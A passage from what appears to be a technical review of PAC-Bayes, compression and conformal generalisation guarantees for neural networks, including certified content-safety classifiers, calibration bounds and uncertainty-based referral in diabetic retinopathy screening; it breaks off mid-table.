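For a majority vote, *b* is at least one half and *a* is at least zero, which again gives a factor of two. Larger lower limits on *a* and *b* tighten the bound. For example, if three networks have equal votes, a wrong majority needs at least two wrong networks, so *b* is at least 2/3 and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. With 101 equal votes the factor is 1.98, so this improvement nearly disappears for a vote over many draws. With unequal votes, finding the smallest possible majority can take a lot of computation.

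In Leblanc and Germain's experiments, the bounds were up to twice as tight as popular alternatives for single classifiers, though sometimes with lower accuracy. Their method also lets a developer choose the voting weights after seeing the data, because the limits on *a* and *b* follow from the weights, not from a sample.

A vote over a whole Gaussian posterior would need infinitely many networks. If a developer saves 100 draws and combines them by vote, the factor of two holds on average over possible sets of 100 draws, but not necessarily for the saved set.

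### Certifying one draw

Blanchard and Fleuret (2007) and Catoni (2007) introduced bounds for a single network drawn from the posterior, known as disintegrated bounds. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) describes a form in which the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density at the drawn weights replaces the KL divergence. In its kl version, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over both the sample and the draw,

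$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(w)\,\|\,R(w)\big)\le\frac1n\left[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right].$$

The proof is nearly the same as for the ordinary bound. Multiplying the exponential by *P*(*w*)/*Q*(*w*) turns an average over the posterior into an average over the prior, which is at most 2√*n*. Markov's inequality then applies to the sample and the draw of *w* together.

Averaged over draws, the log ratio equals the KL divergence, so a typical draw has about the same penalty as the random classifier. If the posterior and prior are Gaussians with the same spread, the log ratio varies between draws with a standard deviation of √(2KL). For a divergence of 8,300 nats, that is about 129 nats, which hardly matters with 60,000 examples.

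Viallard and colleagues removed this variation in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) by using the Rényi divergence. Its second-order version is

$$D_2(Q\,\|\,P)=\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right],$$

which is the same for every draw but never smaller than the KL divergence. For two Gaussians with the same spread, it is exactly twice as large. In the earlier MNIST example with a random prior, doubling the penalty of 0.138 nats per example would raise the certificate from 31.6% to about 43%. With a learned prior and a penalty of 0.0001 nats, doubling would make almost no difference.

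Single-draw bounds also restrict the developer's choices. The ordinary theorem holds for every posterior at once, but Viallard and colleagues' bound holds only for the posterior that one fixed training algorithm produces. A developer who tries several algorithms must divide the failure probability among them. A developer who draws 20 networks and keeps the best must also divide it, although using *δ*/20 for each adds only about 3 nats to the log-ratio bound. The drawn network's weights also include random noise from the posterior, so it may be less accurate than the network at the posterior's centre.

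*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) applies single-draw bounds to a distribution over voting weights. One draw of the weights gives a fixed majority vote, and the bound covers that vote.

### Describing a network in few bits

A bound for one chosen network seems impossible with a Gaussian prior, because a posterior concentrated on a single point has infinite KL divergence from the prior. Compression avoids the infinite divergence by limiting the weights to a finite set of values and giving every possible network a positive prior probability.

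The prior comes from a code that describes each network as a string of bits. If no string is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the sum of 2<sup>−length</sup> over all the strings is at most one. A network with a description of *L* bits can therefore have a prior probability of at least 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. For a posterior that puts all its probability on that network,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\ln\frac{1}{P(w)}\le L\ln2.$$

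The developer must choose the code used to describe networks before seeing the sample, but can choose the network afterwards. The guarantee is in effect a union bound that gives networks with shorter descriptions a larger share of the failure probability.

Encoding the length of a 1,000-bit description takes about 16 more bits, which brings the KL term to about 704 nats. With 60,000 examples and no training errors, the bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%. But storing a million weights at only one bit each gives a KL term of 693,000 nats, which makes the bound vacuous. Under the same conditions, certifying an error rate of at most 5% allows about 4,430 bits in total, or one bit for every 226 of the million weights.

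Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to networks of practical size in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet classifiers, though they acknowledged that the bounds were far from tight. Lotfi and colleagues tightened the bounds considerably in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They trained only a few numbers and used a fixed random matrix to expand these into changes to all the weights. They also rounded the trained numbers to a small set of values. In 2024 they extended the approach to language models with SubLoRA, which applies the same restriction to low-rank adapters.

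*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) disputes the claim in the 2022 title. It argues that a tight bound for a compressed network may measure the quality of the compression rather than explain why the original network generalises. Compressed networks can have much higher training error than ordinary networks, which often have almost none. The KL divergence also stayed almost constant as the training set grew, although a good explanation should reflect how the learning problem changes with more data. This objection does not affect the validity of the certificates for the compressed networks.

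### Certifying content-safety classifiers

Compression suits small changes to a large pretrained model, because the original model can be part of the decoder and only the changes have to be encoded. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, used this to certify language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They adapted five such classifiers: two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

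They trained an adapter in the usual way, rounded each of its weights to two or four bits, and compressed the result with Brotli, a standard file compressor. They calculated the bound from the compressed file's length plus the length of any other sample-dependent information the decoder would need, such as the choice of settings. They used the same examples for training and certification, and each certificate holds with 95% probability.

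Ordinary low-rank adapters (LoRA) were far too long to give a useful bound. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, they took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even 0.8 million bits is about 1.8 nats per example, which would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 93% for a classifier with a 14% error rate, well above the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The most compact adapter, LoRA-GT, trains only one, two or four numbers per layer. Fixed matrices expand these numbers into changes to all the layer's weight matrices. With one number per layer, the adapter for the largest Llama Guard model has 32 trainable numbers. Rounding to two bits makes each one −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale. The numbers take 64 bits and the scale takes 16. These 80 bits equal 55 nats, or 0.07 nats per example on a dataset of 792 examples. An earlier version of the adapter stored a separate scale for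 each layer, and those scales took 512 bits.

The table gives the range across the five models. The LoRA results are for the settings with the lowest test error, and the LoRA-GT results are for the settings with the lowest certificate.

| Dataset | Examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
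| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

All the LoRA certificates were vacuous, but on BeaverTails the LoRA-GT certificates were within two percentage points of the test error. The compact classifiers' test errors there were 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's, and most of that loss came from training so few numbers, not from rounding them. On Egida, which consists of attempts to trick a model into unsafe answers, three of the five error rates rose by more than 75%, although Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight.

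On the two smaller datasets, rounding to two bits per number gave better average certificates than rounding to four. On the larger ones, four bits were better, because the shorter two-bit description saved little per example and the coarser rounding added errors. Lamb and colleagues also certified limits of 0.129 to 0.160 on the Brier score for BeaverTails.

The adapter is so short that most of the classifier's ability comes from the original model, which is part of the prior. The certificate is therefore valid only if that model was not trained on the certification examples. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap, but the datasets are public, and a developer who did not train the original model may have no way to check. A company could avoid this problem by certifying a classifier on its own recent, unpublished examples.

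They also conclude that the complexity of the adapter affects the certificate more than the size of the original model. Ordering the adapters by length matched ordering them by certificate in 39 of 40 comparisons, partly because the formula penalises length directly. This agreement does not show that shorter adapters work better on new data, and the LoRA classifiers with vacuous bounds were usually the most accurate.

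An appendix compares the PAC-Bayes certificates with bounds from held-out data. The certificates were tighter when the held-out share was very small, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bounds became tighter once about 10% of the examples were held out on these two datasets, or about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within three points of each other.

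For Egida, the held-out 10% is only 79 examples. A held-out bound can also cover the more accurate LoRA classifier. If it made 8 errors on the 79 examples, the Chernoff bound would limit its error rate to about 20%, roughly half the PAC-Bayes certificates for the compact classifiers. Training on only the other 713 examples might make it slightly less accurate, but the difference would have to be large to change the conclusion. Lamb and colleagues present small datasets as the main argument for their method, and these figures weaken that argument.

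They also compared ways of choosing the settings of LoRA-GT for the smallest Llama Guard model. Choosing the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data gave a slightly lower average test error over the four datasets (20.9%) than choosing the lowest certificate (21.7%). The difference was larger on Egida (16.8% against 20.4%), because the shortest adapter had the lowest certificate.

### Language models and verifiable tasks

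The code for a network trained from scratch has to describe everything the network learned. If the code stores rounded weights, its length grows with the number of weights, however little the network learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead of the weights.

1. A "student" language model generates candidate batches of text, using a random seed that is part of the code.
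2. A stronger "teacher", trained on real text, selects one batch in such a way that the selected text follows the teacher's distribution.
3. The code records the number of the selected candidate. This takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions, so it costs little when they nearly agree.
4. The student trains on the selected batch, and the process repeats.

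Anyone with the student's starting weights, the seed and the recorded numbers could rebuild the student without the teacher. Finding the right candidates can take exponentially long, but Qiu and colleagues could calculate the code's length without generating the code, and the length is all the bound uses from it.

The tested models had about 20 training tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common ratio for efficient training. The bounds were tighter than those from an idealised version of 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. They also tightened as the models grew, up to the billion-weight scale, because the code grew more slowly than the training data. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes. These results support the idea that large networks learn simpler functions than their number of weights suggests. However, the bounds apply only to the student's average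 log loss in predicting the next token. They don't limit how often its answers are false, and they don't cover the teacher.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) certifies the accuracy of complete answers on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce right and wrong answers. The proof treats the answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the weights and separate random noise, much as the reparametrisation trick does for weights, so the bound covers both new prompts and new noise.

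Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA adapter, then trained a student with a very compact adapter to imitate it. After rounding, the student's adapter was on average about 15,000 times smaller than the teacher's. The compressed students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The bound therefore shows that training improved performance on new problems of the same kind.

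These guarantees needed between about 439,000 and 2.5 million problems, far more data than most developers have. The experiments used a model with four billion weights, and Zhu and colleagues note that similar compression may not work for much larger models.

### Leaving the network unmodified

A certificate for a compressed network does not automatically hold for the original. If the compressed network's error rate is at most 20% and the two networks disagree on 15% of new inputs, the original's error rate could be as high as 35%. If nobody has measured the disagreement, the certificate gives no useful limit on the original's error rate, even though the original is usually more accurate.

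*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) makes the same objection and proposes a bound that applies directly to a trained network. Than and Phan divide the possible inputs into regions (200 in their main experiments) and count the training examples in each. The bound is the training error plus a penalty based on these counts. For 30 ImageNet classifiers with test errors of 12% to 30%, their simplest way of choosing the regions gave bounds of 40% to 56%.

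These bounds do not provide a sound guarantee. With the simplest regions, the penalty is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because it does not depend on the network. A network could memorise the label of every training image and give the same label to every other image. Its training error would be zero, so the bound on its true error rate would be 36.65%. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the network would be wrong on almost every new image. The theorem covers this example because it allows the network to depend on the training data in any way, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. The proof appears to treat the training examples as if they were still random after the network had been fitted to them.

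A valid bound cannot rely only on the training error and the positions of the training inputs, because a network that learns and one that memorises can have the same training error on the same inputs. PAC-Bayes distinguishes the two networks by how far the weights moved or how many bits describe the network, and a held-out bound distinguishes them by their errors on labelled examples not used in training.

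Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use a valid but indirect method. They certify a simpler network, called a surrogate, and then measure how often it disagrees with the original on new data. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree, so

$$R(\text{original})\le R(\text{surrogate})+\Pr(\text{they disagree}).$$

Disagreement can be measured on unlabeled data, and the binomial tail bound then gives an upper limit on its true rate. The original network can have any architecture and training method, provided that these data played no part in its training.

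The results below are for a small convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The original networks had test errors of 0.5% and 5.8%, respectively. Each bound holds with 99% probability.

| Surrogate or method | Limit for the original, MNIST | Limit for the original, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
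| PAC-Bayes random classifier | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Than and Phan's method | 86.6% | 90.6% |

The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate had a certified error bound of 20.2%, so disagreement added about 15 points to the original network's bound. Most of the disagreements must have been the surrogate's mistakes, since its test error was 15.0% and the original's was 5.8%. But there is no way to tell from unlabelled images which network was right, so the bound must include every disagreement as a possible error by the original. Improving the original therefore may not lower its bound, and can raise it if the surrogate does not also improve.

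The tightest results came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and certified on the rest, which is a held-out bound for the surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues also set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure how often the surrogate and the original network disagree. If those images were labeled, the Chernoff bound would directly give an upper limit of about 6.6% on the original network's error rate. The method is therefore mainly useful when new inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive, as with hospital scans that only a specialist can diagnose.

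One can also use the disagreement bound to check whether compression has damaged a network. For two language models that classify Amazon reviews, Bazinet and colleagues showed that rounding the weights to four bits could raise the error rate by at most about two percentage points. The compressed models were still too large for a useful bound on the error rate itself, so the result only limits how much it changed.

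## What can be guaranteed about confidence itself

A classifier with a 2% error rate makes about 20 errors on 1,000 patients. All 20 could fall in a subgroup of 50, such as people with a rare lung condition. The error rate in that subgroup would then be 40%, although a 2% certificate for the whole population would still be correct. In a subgroup of 20 or fewer, the classifier could be wrong about every patient. In general, a limit of *ε* on the average error allows an error rate of up to *ε*/*g*, capped at 100%, in a subgroup that makes up a share *g* of the population.

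The classifier could have a low ECE and still be overconfident on the subgroup. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.99 to all 1,000 predictions and is right 98% of the time. Its ECE is only 0.01, but its accuracy for the 50 patients in the subgroup is 60%.

### A PAC-Bayes bound on calibration error

Fujisawa and Futami (2024), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification*, bounded the difference between a network's ECE on its training sample and its ECE on new data. The standard PAC-Bayes theorem does not cover this case because the ECE is not an average of separate losses. How much one prediction adds to it depends on the other predictions in the same group, or bin. For *B* bins of equal width and *n* training examples, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

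$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{new}}(w)-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}(w)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+B\ln2+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda}+\frac{4\lambda}{n}.$$

ECE<sub>new</sub> is the average ECE over fresh samples of *n* examples, and *λ* is a positive number fixed in advance. At the best *λ*, the right-hand side equals 4√(*A*/*n*), where *A* is the numerator of the fraction. The term *B* ln 2 appears because confidence can be too high or too low in each of the *B* bins, which gives 2<sup>*B*</sup> combinations.

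The bound is loose for the MNIST networks described earlier. The network with a random prior had a KL divergence of about 8,300 nats on 60,000 examples, so the limit on the difference is about 1.5, although the ECE can never exceed 1. A learned prior reduced the divergence to about 3 nats on 30,000 examples. With 31 bins and *δ* = 0.05, this gives a limit of about 0.12, most of which comes from the bins. The certified error rate for the same network was within about half a percentage point of its test error.

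Even on new data, binning distorts the ECE in two ways, so it differs from the true calibration error. Errors within a bin can cancel out, which lowers the ECE. If half the cases in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time, both averages are 0.85 and the measured gap is zero, although the true gap is 0.10 for every case. Chance variation in the observed accuracy raises the ECE. With 100 predictions in a bin and a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy typically misses by about three percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.03.

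Fujisawa and Futami bound the total distortion by assuming that the true accuracy changes by at most *L* times any change in confidence. The cancelling errors then add at most (1 + *L*)/*B*, which falls as the number of bins rises, while the *B* ln 2 term grows. Balancing the two takes roughly *n*<sup>1/3</sup> bins, and the remaining error shrinks like 1/*n*<sup>1/3</sup>, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples. If *L* = 1, the true calibration error of the MNIST network with the learned prior could differ from the measured ECE by up to 0.15.

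These figures apply only to confidence in the top class. Calibrating the probabilities of all *K* classes together requires bins that divide a *K*-dimensional space, and the rate falls to 1/*n*<sup>1/(*K*+2)</sup>. With ten classes, halving the error would take about 4,000 times as many examples.

### Recalibrating with the bound

The bound is more useful for recalibration, where a developer keeps the network fixed and uses separate data to fit a small correction to its outputs. The posterior then covers only the correction's few parameters, and the prior can use everything learned from the training data, so the KL divergence is usually small.

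Fujisawa and Futami derived a recalibration method from this. It minimises the Brier score on the recalibration data plus *α*KL/*n*, where the developer picks *α* from eight values between 0 and 1. They use the Brier score instead of the ECE because the ECE has no usable gradient. In the 2024 version, they justify this by incorrectly stating that the ECE never exceeds the Brier score. A two-class network that is always right with confidence 0.99 has an ECE of 0.01 but a Brier score, summed over both classes, of 0.0002. However, the square of the ECE never exceeds the Brier score, so a low Brier score still limits the ECE.

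In the experiments, the correction was a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. An earlier method used the same kind of correction but trained it on the ELBO. The table shows the ECE for six of the eight classifiers, with the correction trained on a version of the new objective that also includes log loss.

| Data and classifier | Uncorrected | Earlier Gaussian process | PAC-Bayes recalibration | Temperature scaling |
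|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random forest | 0.143 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| MNIST, one-layer network | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt (8×64d) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.022 |

The new method usually improved on the earlier Gaussian process, but it beat temperature scaling on four of the eight classifiers and lost on the other four. It left AlexNet's very large error unchanged, while temperature scaling removed most of it. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because Fujisawa and Futami estimate that the error from binning 1,000 examples can be on the order of 0.1, larger than most of the ECEs in the table. They found some correlation between the KL divergence and the change in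 ECE on new data, as the bound suggests, but binning error made these measurements noisy too.

The guarantee also does not quite fit the method, because it covers a correction drawn at random from the posterior, while the algorithm uses the average of several draws.

### Calibration guarantees without bins

Later work by the same researchers and others replaces the ECE with the smooth calibration error, which needs no bins. For a binary classifier that gives the positive class a probability *p*, with outcome *Y* equal to 0 or 1, the smooth calibration error is the largest average of *h*(*p*)(*Y* − *p*) over all functions *h* that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. Without the slope limit, *h* could switch freely between 1 where *p* is too low and −1 where it is too high, and the average would be the full calibration error. With the limit, if the two halves of the bin described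 above made up all the cases, *h* could change by only 0.06 between them, and the smooth calibration error would be 0.003 instead of 0.10.

This makes the smooth calibration error easier to estimate. For a fixed classifier, its value on *n* held-out examples is typically within about 1/√*n* of the true value. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, bounded the error on new data by the error on the training data plus a term for the complexity of the model class. They applied this bound to boosted decision trees, kernel methods and two-layer neural networks.

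*$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) proves that ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters can control smooth calibration error. A weak penalty allows overfitting, while a strong one prevents the model from correcting its own miscalibration. The theory covers recalibration with certain kernel methods, but its constants are so large that, even with the best penalty, the formula for kernel ridge regression guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only after about 140 million examples. In one experiment with kernel logistic regression, an extremely strong penalty also brought the error close to zero, because the model predicted the base rate for every input.

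Certifying the full calibration error requires an assumption, because the true frequency could jump between 0 and 1 at confidences that differ only in the tenth decimal place, and no realistic sample would show it. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods of handling this for binary classifiers. One assumes that the frequency rises with the stated probability, or at least does not go up and down too much. The other adds a little random noise to each stated probability. This mixes cases with similar probabilities, so the frequency changes gradually and the developer knows its maximum slope without assuming it. Noise with a scale of 1/64 barely affected the AUROC in three tests on text and images.

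Certifying the calibration error to within 0.01 or 0.02 still took about ten million labelled examples. In Ciosek and colleagues' artificial tests, the ordinary ECE did well on three of four problems, but on the fourth its error stayed large however many examples they added. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error by fitting a correction to the probabilities and measuring how much it lowers the loss. The correction may miss some of the miscalibration, so the estimate is a lower bound. It can show that a model is miscalibrated, but it can't certify that the calibration error is small.

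A simpler solution is to restrict the classifier to a few levels of confidence. If it is right on 190 of 200 held-out cases at one level, an exact binomial interval puts its accuracy at that level between about 91% and 98%, with 95% confidence. Fewer levels make the intervals narrower, but each level then covers a more varied group of cases. With only one level, every prediction would have the same confidence, equal to the classifier's overall accuracy.

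### What a certified Brier score implies

The Brier score is easier to certify than the calibration error because it is an average of separate losses between 0 and 1. The ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem therefore applies without bins or assumptions about smoothness. Squared error is convex, so the certificate for the random classifier also covers the averaged classifier.

Let *η*(*p*) be the true frequency of the positive class among cases with stated probability *p*. Writing *p* − *Y* as (*p* − *η*) + (*η* − *Y*) and squaring it gives

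$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-Y)^2\big]}_{\text{Brier score}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\eta(p))^2\big]}_{\text{squared calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(p)(1-\eta(p))\big]}_{\text{variance of the outcome}}.$$

The cross term disappears because *Y* averages to *η*(*p*) among cases with the same *p*. The variance cannot be negative, so the mean squared calibration error is at most the Brier score. A certified Brier score of 0.04 therefore limits the root-mean-square gap between probability and frequency to √0.04 = 0.2, and the average absolute gap is no larger.

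The gap can reach 0.2 only if the variance is zero. This happens, for example, when a classifier gives every sick patient a probability of 0.8 and every healthy one 0.2, so that it is always right but underconfident. Uniform overconfidence raises the score more for the same gap. If a classifier always states a probability of 1 and is right with frequency *f*, its Brier score is 1 − *f*, so a score of 0.04 means that its confidence is only four percentage points too high. But a low average score is still compatible with severe errors in a small group. A classifier with the same score of 0.04 could be completely certain and wrong on 4% of patients if it is certain and right on the rest.

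On noisy tasks, the limit constrains calibration only weakly. If every patient's true risk is either 0.1 or 0.9, even a model that predicts each risk exactly has a Brier score of 0.09, which allows a calibration gap of 0.3. The limits of 0.129 to 0.160 that Lamb and colleagues certified for content-safety classifiers allow gaps of 0.36 to 0.40.

### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a set of possible classes instead of a probability. It works with any trained classifier. The common "split" version uses held-out examples.

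1. Give each of, say, 999 held-out X-rays a score equal to one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class.
2. Sort the scores. For 95% coverage, take the 950th smallest as the threshold. Suppose that it is 0.85.
3. For a new X-ray, include every class whose score is at most 0.85, meaning every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.22 for bronchitis and 0.08 for no disease would give the set "pneumonia or bronchitis".

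The proof assumes only that the new case and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is among the lowest 950 with probability at least 95%. Errors in the classifier's probabilities, even large ones, change the size of the sets but not this guarantee.

The 95% is an average over held-out samples as well as new patients. For any one sample of 999, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points. A hospital that wants a PAC-style guarantee, with coverage of at least 95% for 95% of held-out samples, would have to use about the 961st score instead of the 950th.

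The coverage guarantee is also an average over easy and hard cases, so small sets can be wrong more often than the overall error rate suggests. Suppose a two-class classifier with 95% coverage returns both classes for 500 of 1,000 patients and a single class for the others. A set with both classes always contains the right answer, so all 50 permitted misses can fall among the single-class sets, which would then be wrong 10% of the time.

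Distribution-free risk control can limit that error rate directly. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2025) tests, for each possible setting of a system, the hypothesis that its risk is too high, and keeps only the settings for which held-out data reject that hypothesis. Suppose a hospital wants an error rate of at most 2% among the X-rays that the network handles alone. With a confidence cut-off of 0.9, the network handles 1,200 held-out X-rays and makes 12 errors. The Chernoff bound with *δ* = 0.05 limits the true error rate to 1.9%, so the cut-off passes. If the hospital had divided *δ* equally among ten possible cut-offs, the limit would be 2.2% and this cut-off would fail. The hospital could avoid dividing *δ* by testing the cut-offs in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure.

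Both methods can easily use Bayesian averaging by taking the score from the averaged classifier. If its probabilities rank the classes better, the sets get smaller or the network can handle more cases. The guarantee holds even if the prior is bad or the approximation to the posterior is crude. PAC-Bayes can remove the need for separate held-out data. *PAC-Bayes Generalization Certificates for Learned Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Sharma et al., 2023) bounds both the coverage and the size of the sets, so a developer can use the same examples to improve the scores and certify the coverage.

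### Why no method can cover every input

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, meaning that the set contains the right class with 95% probability whatever the input *x*. Vovk proved in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (2012) that no method can guarantee this for every possible population and still be useful. If the inputs vary continuously, a method with this guarantee has to include each class, right or wrong, with at least 95% probability at almost every input.

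To see why, suppose a class seems absurd for an input *x*, and suppose a second population is identical to the first except in a tiny region around *x*, where the absurd class is always correct. If only one patient in a billion falls in that region, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly look the same in both populations, so the method would behave the same in both. The method must include the absurd class at *x* with 95% probability in the second population, so it must include it just as often in the first. More data would not help, because the region can always be made smaller.

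In *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) asked whether a method could provide a weaker guarantee, coverage in every subgroup above a certain size. To get 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the population, a developer can simply raise the overall coverage to 99.5%. Among 1,000 patients there would be about five misses, and even if all five fell in the same subgroup of 50, its coverage would be 90%. The researchers proved that essentially no method can do better when it has to protect all such subgroups, so the prediction sets will often be too large to help.

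### Coverage for chosen groups

Useful guarantees are possible for groups the developer names in advance. The simplest method sets a separate threshold for each group, using only held-out cases from that group. In the opening example, the classifier's many errors on the 50 patients would raise their threshold, so their prediction sets would usually contain more than one class.

The groups can also be the classes. The earlier classifier, which called everyone healthy when 5% had a disease, would have 95% coverage. With a separate threshold for the disease, the prediction sets must include it for at least 95% of the people who have it.

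Each group needs at least 19 labelled cases to support 95% coverage, because with fewer the required rank would be higher than the number of scores. With 50 cases, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the true coverage still varies by about three percentage points from one held-out sample to another. Groups that nobody specified have no guarantee beyond the overall average.

Developers can also calibrate probabilities by group. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2018) shows how to adjust a predictor until its probabilities are approximately calibrated in every group from a large, possibly overlapping collection. This method would have shown that the confidence of 0.99 in the opening example was unjustified if the collection had included the rare lung condition.

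### The Bayesian answer for a single case

A Bayesian network gives a probability for each individual input. The impossibility result does not apply to it because its prior and likelihood rule out most populations in advance. A prior that favours smooth functions, for example, gives almost no probability to a population that differs only in a tiny region around one input.

If the prior and the model are right, the predicted probability for an input is the best possible summary of the evidence, but it may still differ from the true frequency for that input. Suppose a certain kind of patient has a risk of either 0.1 or 0.9, each with a prior probability of one half, and there are no data on such patients. The correct Bayesian prediction is 0.5, which is 40 percentage points from the true frequency in either case. The prediction is calibrated only over many different problems, in half of which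 the risk is 0.9. After ten such patients, nine of them sick, the prediction would be almost exactly 0.9, and the prior would hardly matter.

If the model is wrong, more data may not help. In the earlier pneumonia example, exact Bayesian averaging settled on a probability of 0.9 although the true frequency was 0.6. Practical networks only approximate the posterior, which adds further error. A developer can look for such failures by comparing predictions with outcomes, but most inputs occur only once, so the developer has to pool similar cases, and the result is again an average.

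## High-stakes classification and changed populations

The best-studied medical test of Bayesian uncertainty is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A network classifies photographs of the retina, and the cases with the most uncertain predictions are referred to a doctor. Most experiments use about 89,000 photographs from the US screening programme EyePACS that the competition website Kaggle released in 2015. Specialists graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe), and researchers usually count grade 2 and above as sight-threatening. About 19% of the photographs are in those grades, so a classifier that never predicted sight-threatening disease would be right about 81% of the time.

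### Referring the doubtful retinas

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, used Monte Carlo dropout and measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of repeated predictions. For detecting disease of any grade, referring the most uncertain 20% of photographs raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%. For sight-threatening disease, referring 30% raised the AUROC (the probability that a diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a healthy one) from 0.927 to 0.956. On Messidor, a separate set of 1,200 photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.955 to 0.978 without retraining.

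The uncertainty was also higher for cases that a doctor would find ambiguous. At one threshold, about 8% of the photographs the network kept came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with nearly 20% of those it referred. Confidence from a single pass through the network was a much worse guide to which cases to refer. When detecting any disease, using it to refer up to 30% of cases gave a lower AUROC than referring cases at random. But dropout uncertainty did not clearly separate retinas from ImageNet photographs of everyday objects. A separate model of the training data did this better.

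Two later studies compared more methods and added a test on APTOS, a set of photographs from India with different cameras and patients. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) used networks with about 2.5 million weights. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) used networks about ten times as large and compared 12 methods. The table gives accuracy with no referrals, then accuracy on the remaining photographs after the half with the most uncertain predictions went to a doctor.

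| Method | US, Filos | India, Filos | US, Band | India, Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 → 86.1% | 76.5 → 77.5% | 88.6 → 95.9% | 86.2 → 87.6% |
| Mean-field posterior | 84.3 → 88.1% | 77.2 → 81.1% | 85.7 → 94.5% | 84.1 → 92.1% |
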